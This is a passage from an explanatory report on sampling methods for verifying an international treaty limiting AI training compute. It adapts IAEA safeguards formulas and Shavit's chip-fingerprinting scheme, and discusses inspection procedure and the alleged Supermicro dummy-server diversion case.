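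The IAEA also starts from an absolute amount. Krieger and Burr's *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation* gives the agency's measure of performance as the probability of finding at least one defective item when there are enough defects to yield a "significant quantity" of nuclear material. For plutonium that quantity is 8 kilograms, roughly what a state would need for a first bomb. If a store holds 500 containers with 2 kilograms each, a state needs to empty four to get that much, so d = 4 and the inspector has to check 264 containers.

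A chip treaty would need its own significant quantity, which would depend on both how many chips are missing and for how long. A run of 10^24 FLOP takes about 23,000 chip-days on H100s at half their rated speed. If the inspector comes once a year, 63 missing chips are enough to complete the run between visits, and finding one of them in a lot of 100,000 takes about 4,640 checks. If the inspector comes every month, the host needs about 760 chips to finish in time, and each visit takes only about 390 checks. Twelve visits take about 4,700 checks, so the yearly effort is practically the same, but monthly visits are better because they can expose a fast violation within weeks. If a host instead keeps 63 chips away all year, the twelve separate samples have a combined detection probability of about 95 percent.

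### Tests that miss defects

An empty slot is easy to recognise, but a fake or altered chip may pass the inspector's test. Let q be the probability that the test identifies a defect when the inspector examines one. Each defect then escapes with probability 1 − qn/N instead of 1 − n/N, and the sample size becomes

n = (N/q)(1 − β^(1/d))

If the test detects only 80 percent of defects, the inspector needs 374 checks instead of 300. For ten defects, the number rises from 25,900 to about 32,400. For a single defect, the formula gives 118,750 checks, which is more than the 100,000 chips in the lot, so the goal cannot be met. Even if the inspector examined every chip, the test would miss the one fake 20 percent of the time.

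The correction assumes that the test fails independently on each fake. This is reasonable when failures come from a worn label or a careless technician, but a host that deliberately makes 1,000 fakes will probably make them all in the same way. Suppose its method has a 20 percent chance of defeating the test on every fake and an 80 percent chance of defeating it on none. The average fake is as likely to pass as before, but a sample of 300 now has a 76 percent chance of exposing the violation instead of 91 percent, and no sample size can raise that chance above 80 percent. Beyond a certain point, the inspector gains more from applying a different test to some of the chips than from applying the first test to more of them.

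### How many are missing

Finding one empty slot shows that the declaration is wrong but gives little indication of how many chips are missing. Suppose the inspector checks 300 chips and six are missing. The best estimate is that 2 percent of the stock, or 2,000 chips, is missing. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.7 to 4.3 percent, or 700 to 4,300 chips.

If only one chip in the sample is absent, the interval for the number missing runs from fewer than ten to about 1,800. A technician's mistake could explain a shortfall of fewer than ten, but 1,800 chips are enough to complete a prohibited training run in two weeks. If none are absent, the inspector can say with 95 percent confidence that fewer than 1,000 are missing. This follows from the detection calculation, since a sample of this size would have a 95 percent chance of including at least one missing chip if 1,000 were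 gone.

Estimation takes much larger samples than detection. To estimate a violation rate of about 2 percent to within half a percentage point, the inspector would need to check about 3,000 chips, ten times as many as it takes to detect a violation of 1 percent. An inspector who finds an empty slot has already detected a discrepancy but should still check the rest of the sample, because the parties will want to know whether it is a clerical error or enough chips are missing to fill a warehouse.

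### Shavit's formula for forbidden training runs

A host can also keep every chip in its declared slot but use some of them for a training run that the treaty forbids. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) calculated how many chips an inspector must examine to catch this. (Chinchilla is a 2022 DeepMind language model.) In his design, each chip's firmware, the built-in software that controls it, interrupts the chip at random moments and records a fingerprint of the part of the model in its memory. The inspector reads the fingerprints from a sample of chips, and the host has to match each one to the records of a training run. Making this match trustworthy is a separate, hard problem, which the sampling formula assumes is solved. Under that assumption, one sampled chip with a fingerprint from a forbidden run is enough to catch the host.

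The number of chips s to sample in each round of inspection is

s ≥ [log(1 − p) / log(1 − (H/(aTC)) × (1 − e^(−f·Tm)))] × Tm/T

The run that the inspector wants to catch takes H/a chip-days, where H is the run's size in FLOP and a is the number of FLOP one chip can perform in a day. If the run lasts T days, it occupies H/(aT) chips. The share of the host's stock that took part is therefore H/(aTC), where C is the number of chips the host owns.

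A chip that took part is only useful as evidence if it recorded a fingerprint. The firmware takes an average of f fingerprints a day at random moments, and rounds are Tm days apart. A chip therefore records no fingerprints during a round with probability e^(−f·Tm), and at least one with probability 1 − e^(−f·Tm). The latter probability plays the same role as q, the chance that the test works. Multiplying it by the share of the stock that took part gives the probability that a randomly drawn chip will provide evidence against the host.

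The ratio of logarithms is the number of draws needed for a detection probability of p. It is calculated as if the inspector put each chip back before drawing the next, which makes no practical difference in a large stock. The last factor, Tm/T, spreads the draws over the rounds during a long run.

Shavit's table of examples has a row for GPT-3, which OpenAI trained in 2020 with 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP. He credits an H100 with 10^15 operations a second, or 8.64 × 10^19 a day, so the run takes about 3,630 chip-days, or ten chips for a year. In a stock of 100,000, that is a share of 0.0001. With one fingerprint every ten days on average (f = 0.1) and monthly rounds, a chip that took part has a 95 percent chance of holding evidence. Each draw therefore incriminates the host with a probability of about 0.000095. For p = 0.9, the inspector needs

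log(0.1) / log(1 − 0.000095) ≈ 24,300

draws a year, or 2,000 a month. This agrees with the table, and it means examining about a quarter as many chips as the host owns.

For large stocks, the formula reduces to a rule that is easier to remember:

inspections per year ≈ 2.42 × (FLOP the whole stock could perform in a year) / H

The 100,000 chips could perform about 10,000 runs of GPT-3's size in a year, and multiplying that by 2.42 gives 24,300 inspections a year. (The 2.42 is ln 10 divided by 0.95, so it changes with p and f.) The number of inspections falls quickly as the forbidden run gets larger. For the same stock, Shavit gives 2,980 a year for a run the size of Google's PaLM (2.56 × 10^24 FLOP) and 60 for a run of 1.27 × 10^26 FLOP.

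A fingerprint from early in a run isn't incriminating, because the host could have stopped before reaching the limit. Only the part of the run beyond H provides evidence, so the stated probability applies to runs of at least 2H. To get the same assurance for runs that only just reach the limit, an inspector has to halve H in the formula, which doubles the number of inspections.

The rule also shows why the host gains little by changing how many chips a run uses and how long it lasts. Using fewer chips for longer makes each draw less likely to select one of them, but the inspector gets more draws before the run ends. Shavit found that stretching a run by up to a hundred times lowers the detection probability by less than 5 percent. If the host uses more chips for a shorter time, a smaller share of them record a fingerprint, but Shavit proves that the larger number of chips always makes detection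 more likely.

### The inspectorate, then and now

Shavit used the formula to estimate how many inspectors the world would need. He assumed a limit of about 10^25 FLOP and, allowing for several years of growth, a world stock of ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. Catching a run within 30 days of its end with 90 percent probability would take about 232,000 inspections a year. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, this would require 232 inspectors, somewhat fewer than the 280 the IAEA had in 2021. He treated the world as a single stock because several hosts might each contribute a few chips to a shared run.

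The world's stock of AI chips has already exceeded that projection, which comes to 30 million H100-equivalents. In January 2026, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in computing for AI, put the cumulative stock at more than 15 million H100-equivalents in *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*. According to a November headline in Epoch AI's *AI chips*, capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. These figures suggest a stock of about 40 million H100-equivalents in late 2026. That estimate is rough because most of the 90 percent intervals in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* span a factor of about two, and its totals include chips that have gone out of service.

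Forbidden runs could be larger now too. The largest training run that Epoch AI had estimated as of July 2026 was xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues sets its ceiling far lower, at 10^24 FLOP.

Number formats have changed as well. Shavit's figure for the H100's speed is for 16-bit arithmetic, but 8-bit formats are now common in training. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* gives the H100's 8-bit rating as 1.979 × 10^15, so the same chip could finish a run of a given size in about half the time. That doubles the number of inspections. With a stock of 40 million H100-equivalents and Shavit's other assumptions, the formula gives:

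| Size of run (H) | Inspections a year, 16-bit | Inspectors, 16-bit | Inspections a year, 8-bit | Inspectors, 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP (draft treaty's ceiling) | 3.1 million | 3,060 | 6.0 million | 6,050 |
| 10^25 FLOP (Shavit's example) | 306,000 | 306 | 605,000 | 605 |
| 5 × 10^26 FLOP (Grok 4) | 6,100 | 6 | 12,100 | 12 |

Shavit's conclusion about the frontier therefore still holds. A dozen inspectors could in principle look for runs of Grok 4's size anywhere in the world. Enforcing a limit of 10^25 would take one to about two times as many inspectors as the IAEA had, and enforcing the draft treaty's ceiling by this method alone would take eleven to twenty-two times as many.

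The gap between these two ends is widening. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. If that continues and the chip stock keeps growing 2.6-fold a year, the work of catching frontier-sized runs will fall by about half each year. The work of enforcing a fixed ceiling will grow 2.6-fold a year, so the number of inspectors needed would rise from 3,060 to more than 20,000 in two years. The ceiling might also have to come down, since better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less computing.

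### Perfect parallelism

The formula assumes, unrealistically, that a host can divide a run among any number of chips and keep them all at full speed. Ten H100s, for example, couldn't hold GPT-3 in memory during ordinary training. At 16 bytes for each of its 175 billion parameters, the model, its gradients and the optimiser state fill about 2,800 gigabytes, and ten H100s have 800. But 40 chips running for three months would use as many chip-days as ten running for a year, so the number of inspections would hardly change.

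The table assumes that chips run at their full rated speed, which is cautious because slower runs are easier to detect. A run at half that speed would take twice as many chip-days and leave twice as many traces, so every number in the table would fall by half. Even then, enforcing the draft treaty's ceiling would require about 1,500 inspectors in the 16-bit case.

At the largest sites, a run can now be shorter than the gap between fingerprints. The biggest known data centre has a capacity of 1.5 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI. At full speed in 16-bit arithmetic, it could finish a run of Grok 4's size in just under four days. With one fingerprint every ten days, only about a third of its chips would record a fingerprint during the run. But the site holds nearly 4 percent of the world's stock, so a chip drawn at random from the whole world would still contain evidence 1.2 percent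 of the time. About 190 draws would give a 90 percent chance of detection, compared with the roughly 500 a month that the formula gives. Shavit's proof about spreading a run over more chips covers this case.

### Logging firmware

The assumptions about firmware are much weaker. Recording a fingerprint means stopping the chip for a moment, and in a synchronised training run the other chips may have to wait. A run on 100,000 chips that records one fingerprint per chip every ten days would be interrupted 10,000 times a day, or about once every nine seconds. If each interruption stops the whole run for one second, about the time an H100 needs to copy most of its memory to the server's main processor, the run loses nearly 12 percent of its time. Shavit thinks hosts would accept a 1 percent overhead far more readily than a 20 percent one.

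One remedy is to record fingerprints less often. Recording one every hundred days cuts the loss to about 1.2 percent, but the chance that a participating chip records one within a month falls from 95 to 26 percent, so the inspector needs up to 3.7 times as many inspections. For runs of Grok 4's size, that would mean 22 inspectors instead of six in the 16-bit case, only 16 more for a tenfold cut in overhead. For the draft treaty's ceiling, it would mean more than 11,000 inspectors.

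The firmware also has to be running. Shavit accepts that a host with unlimited physical access can defeat a chip's defences, and relies on the inspector to notice the damage afterwards. He also describes subtler tricks, such as going back to an older firmware version that doesn't log, or installing the logging version just before an inspection. The chipmaker might also build in a way to turn logging off. If any such method works on one chip without leaving a trace, it probably works on all of them, and more inspections won't help.

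Shavit concluded that some fraction of chips would have to be exempt from logging, at least at first, and that the guarantee would cover only the rest. Owners use the same hardware for climate models and other scientific work, and he knew of no straightforward way for firmware to tell this work from training. Exempting even one percent of the world's current stock would leave out 400,000 H100-equivalents, which could complete a run of Grok 4's size in about a month at half speed.

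Older chips pose a similar problem. Shavit wrote that hundreds of thousands had already been sold, and that many lacked the necessary security features and might be impossible to upgrade. By the end of 2025, the five largest designers had shipped about 20 million, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*. If 1% of those can't run the firmware, their owners could together use them to match Grok 4's training run in under three months. The formula also assumes that C includes every chip, but smuggled chips that are missing from the records can't be sampled. Epoch AI puts the number of these in China alone at between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents through 2025.

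## Sampling a stock of unequal chips spread over many sites

The sample sizes so far treat all chips as equal, but real stocks mix several generations. In January 2026, Epoch AI estimated that one new model, the B300, made up most of the computing capacity Nvidia was selling, while millions of older chips remained in service. A host that wants to hide capacity will take its best chips, because they provide the most computing power per defect.

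Suppose the hypothetical state now declares 270,000 chips: 20,000 new ones worth 4 H100-equivalents each, 50,000 H100s, and 200,000 old ones worth 0.3 each. The total is 190,000 H100-equivalents. The parties want a 95 percent chance of detecting a loss of 1,900 H100-equivalents, which is 1 percent of the capacity and enough to complete a prohibited run in about 12 days.

If the host takes only old chips, it has to remove more than 6,300, and a random sample of 128 from the whole stock is enough. If it takes only new chips, it has to remove 475, and the sample has to be about 1,700. The inspector doesn't know which chips the host will take, so a uniform sample has to be the larger size.

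### A separate sample for each kind of chip

The inspector can do much better by dividing the lot into strata. A stratum is a part of the lot whose items are alike, such as all chips of one model. In a statistical manual for nuclear inspectors, the IAEA (1982) applies the single-stratum formula to each stratum as if the host took the whole amount from there:

n_i = N_i(1 − β^(x_i/M))

Here N_i is the number of chips in stratum i, x_i is the capacity of each chip in that stratum, M is the amount of lost capacity the inspection must detect, and β is as before. The inspector rounds each result up.

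| Chips | Number | Capacity of each | Total capacity | Removals needed to hide 1,900 | Checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New | 20,000 | 4 | 80,000 | 475 | 126 |
| H100 | 50,000 | 1 | 50,000 | 1,900 | 79 |
| Old | 200,000 | 0.3 | 60,000 | 6,334 | 95 |
| All | 270,000 | | 190,000 | | 300 |

The plan takes 300 checks instead of 1,700. An obvious worry is that the host could take a little from each stratum, so that no single sample has a good chance of finding anything. But this doesn't help it. If the host takes M_i from stratum i, and these amounts add up to M, then

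P(miss in stratum i) = (1 − n_i/N_i)^(M_i/x_i) = β^(M_i/M)

P(miss everywhere) = β^(M_1/M) × β^(M_2/M) × … = β^((M_1 + M_2 + …)/M) = β

The IAEA's manual has an example with seven strata at a uranium fuel plant. A host that spreads its diversion over five of them has a 30 to 85 percent chance of escaping detection in each, but only a 4.4 percent chance of escaping detection in all five.

The proof depends on the chance of a miss falling by the same factor for every extra unit of capacity taken. This fails when single items are large compared with M or when the host can take part of an item. *Multi-stratum Detection Probability Calculations for IAEA Safeguards* (Bevill, Krieger and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which the host needs 75 kilograms of uranium-235 and each cylinder of enriched uranium holds 60. The host can take nearly all of one cylinder and the rest from depleted uranium,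 which avoids touching a second cylinder. The detection probability is then 11.2 percent, compared with at least 13.2 percent if it takes everything from one stratum. In the paper's plutonium example, splitting the removal between strata lowers the probability from 90.8 to 84.6 percent. This matters less for chips, because the host can't remove part of a chip and 475 removals is a large number.

### What one chip is worth

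The plan's accuracy depends on the values of x_i. To convert a chip into H100-equivalents, analysts divide its peak operations per second by the H100's, and the result depends on which operations they count. Epoch AI counts 8-bit operations, which makes Google's TPUv7 equivalent to about 2.3 H100s. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues defines an H100-equivalent as 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, or a score of 15,824 on an American export-control measure that multiplies speed by the number of bits in each input.

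These definitions agree for the H100 but not for the B300. The B300 performs about 2.5 times as many 16-bit operations as an H100, but is unusually fast at 4-bit arithmetic, which raises its export-control score to 3.8 times the H100's. The H100 has no 4-bit mode and must do the same work in 8-bit arithmetic, so a B300 is worth about 7.6 H100s to a developer who can use 4-bit arithmetic throughout. In late 2025, the Institute for Progress's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China* found no evidence that anyone was yet using such low-precision features at scale, but projected that some developers might start in 2026.

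Suppose the new chips in the example are really worth 7.6 each instead of 4. The host then needs to take only 250 of them, and the 126 checks have a 79 percent chance of detecting this instead of 95 percent. Planning for the higher value would raise the number of checks to 239. This would take little extra effort, and it may be easier than getting two governments to agree on how developers will train models in three years.

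Peak speed also leaves out memory, which limits the size of the model a group of chips can hold. The H200 computes as fast as the H100 but has 141 gigabytes of memory instead of 80. Scher and colleagues therefore also limit the memory of an unmonitored cluster to 1,280 gigabytes, the total for 16 H100s. Ten H200s exceed this limit. Chips can differ even more when running finished models, and in November 2026 Epoch AI published an index that compares them for this purpose by speed, memory and communication between chips.

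Grouping similar models introduces another error. Epoch AI's *Methodology* counts H200s with H100s and B100s with B200s, which is reasonable for an estimate of world sales. In an inspection plan, it would let the host choose the best chips in each group. *Consequences of non-zero item variability on the IAEA's inspection sampling plans* examines the same problem in plans for nuclear material. If half of the 20,000 new chips were worth 5 and half 3, the average would still be 4. But the host could reach 1,900 with 380 of the better chips, and the detection probability would fall to 91 percent. The inspector can avoid this by using the value of the best chip in each stratum.

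The mix of models can matter more than the count. According to press reports cited in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia catalogued the equivalent of only about 86,000 at its sites. Epoch AI converts the gap of 50,000 chips into about 111,000 H100-equivalents by assuming that 80 percent of them were B200s. If only half were, the gap would be closer to 88,000. (The allegation that these chips reached China is unproven.)

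### Selecting chips in proportion to their capacity

When x_i is small compared with M, the formula for each stratum is nearly the same as

n_i ≈ ln(1/β) × N_i x_i / M

so each stratum receives checks in proportion to its total capacity. The IAEA's manual reaches almost the same allocation from game theory. The inspector can also do without strata and give each chip a chance of selection proportional to its capacity.

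To do this, the inspector lists the chips in any order and keeps a running total of their declared capacity, which ends at 190,000. A computer then draws random numbers between 0 and 190,000, and the inspector checks the chip at which the running total passes each number. A new chip is four times as likely to come up as an H100 and about 13 times as likely as an old chip. If chips worth 1,900 are missing, each draw has a 1 percent chance of landing on one of them, whichever models the host took. The inspector therefore needs

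ln(0.05) / ln(0.99) ≈ 299

draws, practically the same number as in the stratified plan. The method is convenient when a stock contains dozens of models, because rounding up in each stratum would add unnecessary checks.

Auditors call this monetary-unit sampling. They select invoices with a probability proportional to their value, so a million-dollar invoice is a thousand times as likely to be chosen as a thousand-dollar one. The National Academies note that the method assumes errors are overstatements and that no item is overstated by more than its recorded value. A missing chip fits that assumption because the host has overstated its capacity by the full amount, but a chip more powerful than declared is an understatement and does not fit. HighBond's *Monetary unit sampling*, a manual for audit software, lists having no zero-value items among the conditions in which the method works best.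 An undeclared chip is in effect a zero-value item, so the method can't select it.

### Estimating the true total

If the inspector finds discrepancies, the parties will want to know how much capacity the host really has. Suppose the inspector draws 300 chips at random from the whole stock, with each chip equally likely to be chosen. The host declared these chips to be worth 240 H100-equivalents in total, but the inspector measures only 234.

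The simplest estimate multiplies the average measured capacity by the number of chips: 234/300 × 270,000 = 210,600. This is more than the host declared, even though the sample shows a shortfall, because the sample happened to include more new chips than average. Even if every chip were exactly as declared, this method would have a margin of error of about 16 percent.

The inspector can remove most of this noise by using the declared values, which are available for every chip. A difference estimator takes the average discrepancy and applies it to the whole stock:

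190,000 + 270,000 × (234 − 240)/300 = 184,600

A ratio estimator instead scales the declared total by the share of declared capacity that the tests confirmed:

190,000 × 234/240 = 185,250

The ratio estimator is usually better if larger items have proportionally larger errors, and the difference estimator if the errors are unrelated to size.

Selecting chips by capacity narrows the estimate further. If 2 percent of every model is missing, the true shortfall is 3,800 H100-equivalents. A difference estimate from 300 chips drawn with equal chances has a margin of error of about 5,200 H100-equivalents, compared with about 3,000 for an estimate from 300 draws weighted by capacity. *Material-based Stratification* gives the general rule that an inspector estimating an average should take more samples where the values vary more. When the same share of every model is missing, the discrepancies vary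 most among the most powerful chips, so selecting by capacity works well for both detection and estimation.

These estimators can mislead when defects are rare. If a sample contains no defects, the ratio and difference estimators both give exactly 190,000, with a calculated margin of error of zero. The inspector should instead report the limit from the detection calculation, that up to 1,900 H100-equivalents could be missing. Auditors have the same difficulty, and the National Academies describe an experiment in which researchers planted errors in a set of accounts to compare the actual confidence levels of several estimators with the stated ones.

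Differences can also reveal errors too small to notice on any one chip. Suppose the new chips are really worth 4.1 H100-equivalents each, so the host has 2,000 more than it declared. A speed test with a random error of 2 percent can't show this on a single chip. The IAEA raises an alarm only when an item differs from its declared value by more than three standard deviations, as Bevill and colleagues explain, and the excess here is little more than one. But the average over 126 chips has a random error of only about 0.007, which makes an excess of 0.1 obvious. The IAEA calculates a similar figure, the D statistic, from its comparisons of operators' and inspectors' measurements, and *The effectiveness of sampling plans based on both item-by-item tests* analyses plans that combine it with alarms for single items. The IAEA also warns that a larger sample doesn't reduce systematic error, so if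 the inspector's test understates every chip by 2.5 percent, testing more chips won't reveal the excess.

### Whole racks

An inspector who has travelled to a data centre and had a rack opened may as well check every chip in it. Ten racks with 72 chips each would give 720 checks, more than twice as many as the plan for the whole stock requires. But these checks provide much less evidence than checks of 720 chips chosen separately, because a host that has removed one chip from a rack has probably removed the others too.

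Statisticians measure this with the within-cluster correlation, which is 0 if the condition of one chip says nothing about its neighbours and 1 if all the chips in a rack are in the same condition. The design effect is the factor by which clustering reduces the value of a sample:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of chips checked in each rack and ρ is the correlation. For 72 chips and a correlation of 0.9, it is 1 + 71 × 0.9 = 64.9. The 720 chips therefore tell the inspector about as much as 720/64.9 ≈ 11 chips chosen independently.

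A direct calculation gives nearly the same result. The 20,000 new chips fill 278 racks, and the host can hide 1,900 H100-equivalents by emptying seven of them. If the inspector picks ten racks at random, the chance that at least one is empty is 23 percent, close to the 24 percent chance that eleven independent checks would find a missing chip.

The inspector should therefore visit many racks and check few chips in each. Checking one chip in each of 126 racks meets the goal for this stratum. Checking all 72 chips in each rack would reduce the number of racks only to 114, while raising the number of chips checked to about 8,200.

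The correlation is hard to know in advance, because the host decides which chips to remove. If the host takes one or two chips from every rack, the correlation is close to zero, and checking ten full racks is almost as good as checking 720 separate chips. But relying on such scattering would give the host a reason to empty whole racks instead, so the cautious assumption is a correlation of 1. Plant-health inspectors have a similar problem with pests, which often cluster in one part of a shipment. Their international standard, *Methodologies for sampling of consignments*, has a separate method for calculating sample sizes in such cases, based on a distribution that allows the infestation rate to vary within the shipment.

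### Many small sites

Suppose the 50,000 H100s are spread over 500 universities and companies, with 100 at each. The 79 chips the plan selects will be at about 73 different sites, so the inspector has to make nearly one trip per chip. Visiting fewer sites and checking more chips at each works poorly. The host can hide 1,900 H100-equivalents by emptying 19 sites. If the inspector checks every chip at 20 random sites, 2,000 chips in all, the chance of finding at least one emptied site is only 55 percent.

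Treating each site as its own stratum would be even worse. The formula gives 0.16 checks for a site with 100 H100s, which the inspector has to round up to one, resulting in 500 visits instead of 73. Small sites should therefore share a stratum, or the inspector should draw chips from the registry regardless of location. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) similarly proposes checking the locations and owners of random samples of chips from manufacture until destruction.

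Some checks don't require a trip. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, rate on-site inspections as highly effective but too costly for routine use. A remote auditor could instead direct a video walkthrough, telling staff where to point the camera, though they consider this easier to fake. They also rate random return requests, which require a customer to send back a particular chip at short notice, as highly effective. These requests would replace 73 trips with 79 parcels. They are well suited to detecting chips that a customer has sold to a smuggler, but would work less well against a state that keeps its hidden chips in a warehouse it controls, since the state could fetch the requested chip and post it.

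Leaving small sites out of the inspection would be risky. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warn that several sites with around 5,000 chips each might carry out a large training run together, so inspectors may have to monitor even fairly small data centres. The later draft treaty's cap of 16 H100-equivalents is much lower, and it counts machines in the same building, or joined by fast connections, as one cluster. Even so, 119 separate sites with 16 H100s each would hold the example's 1,900 H100-equivalents without any of them being monitored. Slow connections between the sites would make a joint training run difficult, but the sampling plan couldn't detect one, because these chips would not be in the lot.

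### Chips declared as the wrong model

A host can also fill every slot and lie about what is in it, most obviously by replacing new chips with old ones and moving the new ones elsewhere. Each swap hides 3.7 H100-equivalents instead of 4, so the host needs 514 swaps instead of 475 removals. The IAEA handles partial losses by replacing x_i in the formula with the amount missing from each item, which here gives 117 checks. The 126 checks already planned are therefore enough if the inspector tests which model each chip is and doesn't just look for empty slots. The inspector can't rely on labels for this. Avellar and Grunewald describe a 2026 indictment alleging that smugglers linked to the server maker Super Micro put genuine-looking labels on dummy servers to fool inspectors.

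The opposite lie, declaring new chips as old ones, is harder to catch. Suppose the host buys 514 extra new chips and declares them as old. It then has 1,900 H100-equivalents more than it declared, all in a stratum where the inspector checks only 95 of 200,000 chips. The chance of selecting even one of the extra chips is about 22 percent. Sampling in proportion to declared capacity has the same weakness, because understating a chip's capacity makes it less likely to be selected.

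Catching this with 95 percent probability would take about 1,160 checks among the old chips, twelve times as many as in the original plan. The inspector could limit the work by using a quick test that only distinguishes old chips from new ones, and saving the full speed test for the 300 chips in the main sample.

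## Checking the selected chips on site

A sampling plan gives the inspector a number of chips to check, but the host still runs the building, employs the technicians and holds the keys. The procedure for a visit has to keep the host from using that control to decide what the inspector sees. For the original declaration of 100,000 H100s and a sample of 300, it could run as follows:

1. The host fixes its inventory list for all sites.
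2. All movement of chips stops.
3. The two sides draw the sample by a method that neither controls.
4. The host gives the inspector access to each selected chip within a time limit.
5. The inspector tests each chip.
6. Both sides sign the findings.

### Why the order matters

If the host can still edit the list after the draw, it only has to correct the selected lines. For example, if a selected slot is empty, the host can record that its chip went for repair last week. The host therefore hands over the list before the draw or, if it considers the full list too sensitive, a commitment to each line. A commitment is a short cryptographic fingerprint, calculated here from the line and a secret random number. The inspector can't read the line from it, but if the host later changes even one digit, the fingerprint no longer matches. With commitments, the host reveals only the 300 selected lines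 after the draw, so the inspector can't search the other 99,700 for duplicate serial numbers.

The host has to stop moving chips before the inspector draws the sample, because a host that learns the sample first needs very few spare chips to hide a shortfall. If 1,000 chips are missing, a sample of 300 will include about three of the empty slots on average. More than 99 percent of the time, a host with eight genuine chips in reserve could fill every empty slot in the sample before the inspector reached it. The inspector would detect the substitutes by checking each chip's identity, but not by checking only that each slot contains a working H100.

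The inspector shouldn't choose the sample alone either, since the host may suspect it of picking the servers of a company it wants to spy on. The simplest solution is to throw dice. Each throw of five ten-sided dice, one for each digit, selects one of 100,000 lines. At three throws a minute, 300 throws take less than two hours.

For a faster draw, each side picks a secret random number and gives the other a commitment to it. Both then reveal their numbers, and a program that both have examined uses the sum to generate the sample. The result is random as long as one side picked its number at random. Without the commitments, the side that reveals last can choose its number after seeing the other's. A sample of 300 has a 5 percent chance of missing all 1,000 empty slots, so a host that tried 100 numbers would almost certainly find one whose sample missed them all. Even with commitments, a host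 that dislikes the result can claim that its computer has crashed. Repeating the draw once would nearly double its chance of avoiding detection, to almost 10 percent. The parties should therefore agree in advance that a refusal to reveal counts as a failed inspection.

The time limit prevents a host from stalling, for example by claiming to look for the key to a locked hall, until a truck delivers the missing chips. With a time limit, the parties must also decide how to treat chips that are legitimately unavailable. If 5 percent of chips fail each year and a repair takes a week, about 100 of the 100,000 chips are in repair at any time, and a sample of 300 will usually include none of them. A sample would include three chips in repair by chance less than once in 200 inspections. If a host reports three, the inspector should ask to see them at the workshop and count them as missing if the host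 can't produce them.

The signed record should contain the random numbers, every test result and any disagreement, and both sides should keep a copy. Otherwise the host could fill an empty slot within an hour of the inspector leaving and then deny that it had been empty, or the inspector's government could alter the results to justify an accusation.

### The Supermicro indictment

In March 2026, US prosecutors unsealed an indictment over an alleged scheme to deceive inspectors of AI hardware. The three defendants all had ties to Supermicro, a Californian company that builds servers around Nvidia chips. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw was a co-founder, Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang a manager in Taiwan, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun a contractor. The Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* alleges that they arranged for a company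 in Southeast Asia to buy about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025 and pose as the end user. A shipping firm allegedly repacked servers in unmarked boxes and sent them to China, including at least $510 million worth within a few weeks in spring 2025. If an eight-chip server cost $400,000, that would be about 10,000 chips, enough to complete a run of 10^24 FLOP in just over two days.

To deceive Supermicro's compliance team, the defendants allegedly staged thousands of "dummy" servers, or non-working replicas, where the buyer was supposed to be storing the real ones. Some stood in a rented warehouse for an audit in August 2025. Before a US Commerce Department inspection that December, surveillance cameras recorded Sun and a broker allegedly unpacking some of the same dummies, using a hair dryer to remove and attach labels and serial number stickers, and putting the dummies back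 in the manufacturer's boxes.

Prosecutors also allege that Chang helped the buyer manage access during audits, arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases for data-centre space, according to NonPro Archive's *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China*. The Next Web's *The dummy server and the chip war* reports a further allegation that a company auditor was off site entertaining himself when he should have been at a separate inspection.

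The case is still open, and the allegations against Liaw and Chang are unproven. In October 2026 Sun pleaded guilty to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and obstruct justice (The Indian Express, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*). He will be sentenced in September 2027 (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*). Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and his trial has moved from November 2026 to March 2027 (Fortune, 2026). Chang had not appeared in court by late November (Hindustan Times, *The Other Nvidia Romance With an Executive at a Company*).

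Supermicro is not a defendant, and it said in August that an internal review had found no evidence that its current senior managers knew of the scheme. According to Mint's *What to know about Super Micro Computer as Singapore probes alleged diversion*, Singapore's Home Affairs Ministry said on 13 November that it was also investigating the company and had received only limited cooperation, which Supermicro disputes.

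If the allegations are true, an inspector who relied on labels would have missed the fraud even after reading every label in the warehouse. But if every server in a room is a dummy, an inspector can expose the fraud by trying to switch on any one of them.

Switching on a boxed server takes preparation, because a server with eight H100s can draw about 10 kilowatts, several times what an ordinary wall socket provides. The host would have to keep a test rack wherever it stores chips, or the inspector would have to bring one. A treaty could also require hosts to list stored chips separately from installed ones, since a large stock of expensive, unused servers is itself unusual.

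### What a fake needs to pass each test

| Test | What a fake needs | Would the alleged replicas pass? |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the label | A sticker with the right number | Yes |
| Reading the fused identifier | Working electronics that report the right number | No |
| Signed reply to a random challenge | The genuine chip's private key, or a hidden link to the genuine chip | No |
| Timed computation | Enough speed to match the declared chip | No |
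| X-ray | Dies and memory stacks of the right size in the right places | Only with real or scrap chips inside |
| Dismantling | Genuine circuits, working or dead | Only with real or scrap chips inside |

The inspector can read the fused identifier only if the server starts up, so a non-working replica would fail this check. A cheap working processor with altered software could still pass. Starting the server from a trusted drive makes this harder, but the cheater might also have altered the processor's built-in firmware.

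A signed reply is a better test of identity, provided the inspector first disconnects the server from the network. A wireless link could still carry the challenge to the genuine chip, so a cautious inspector would test the server inside a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals.

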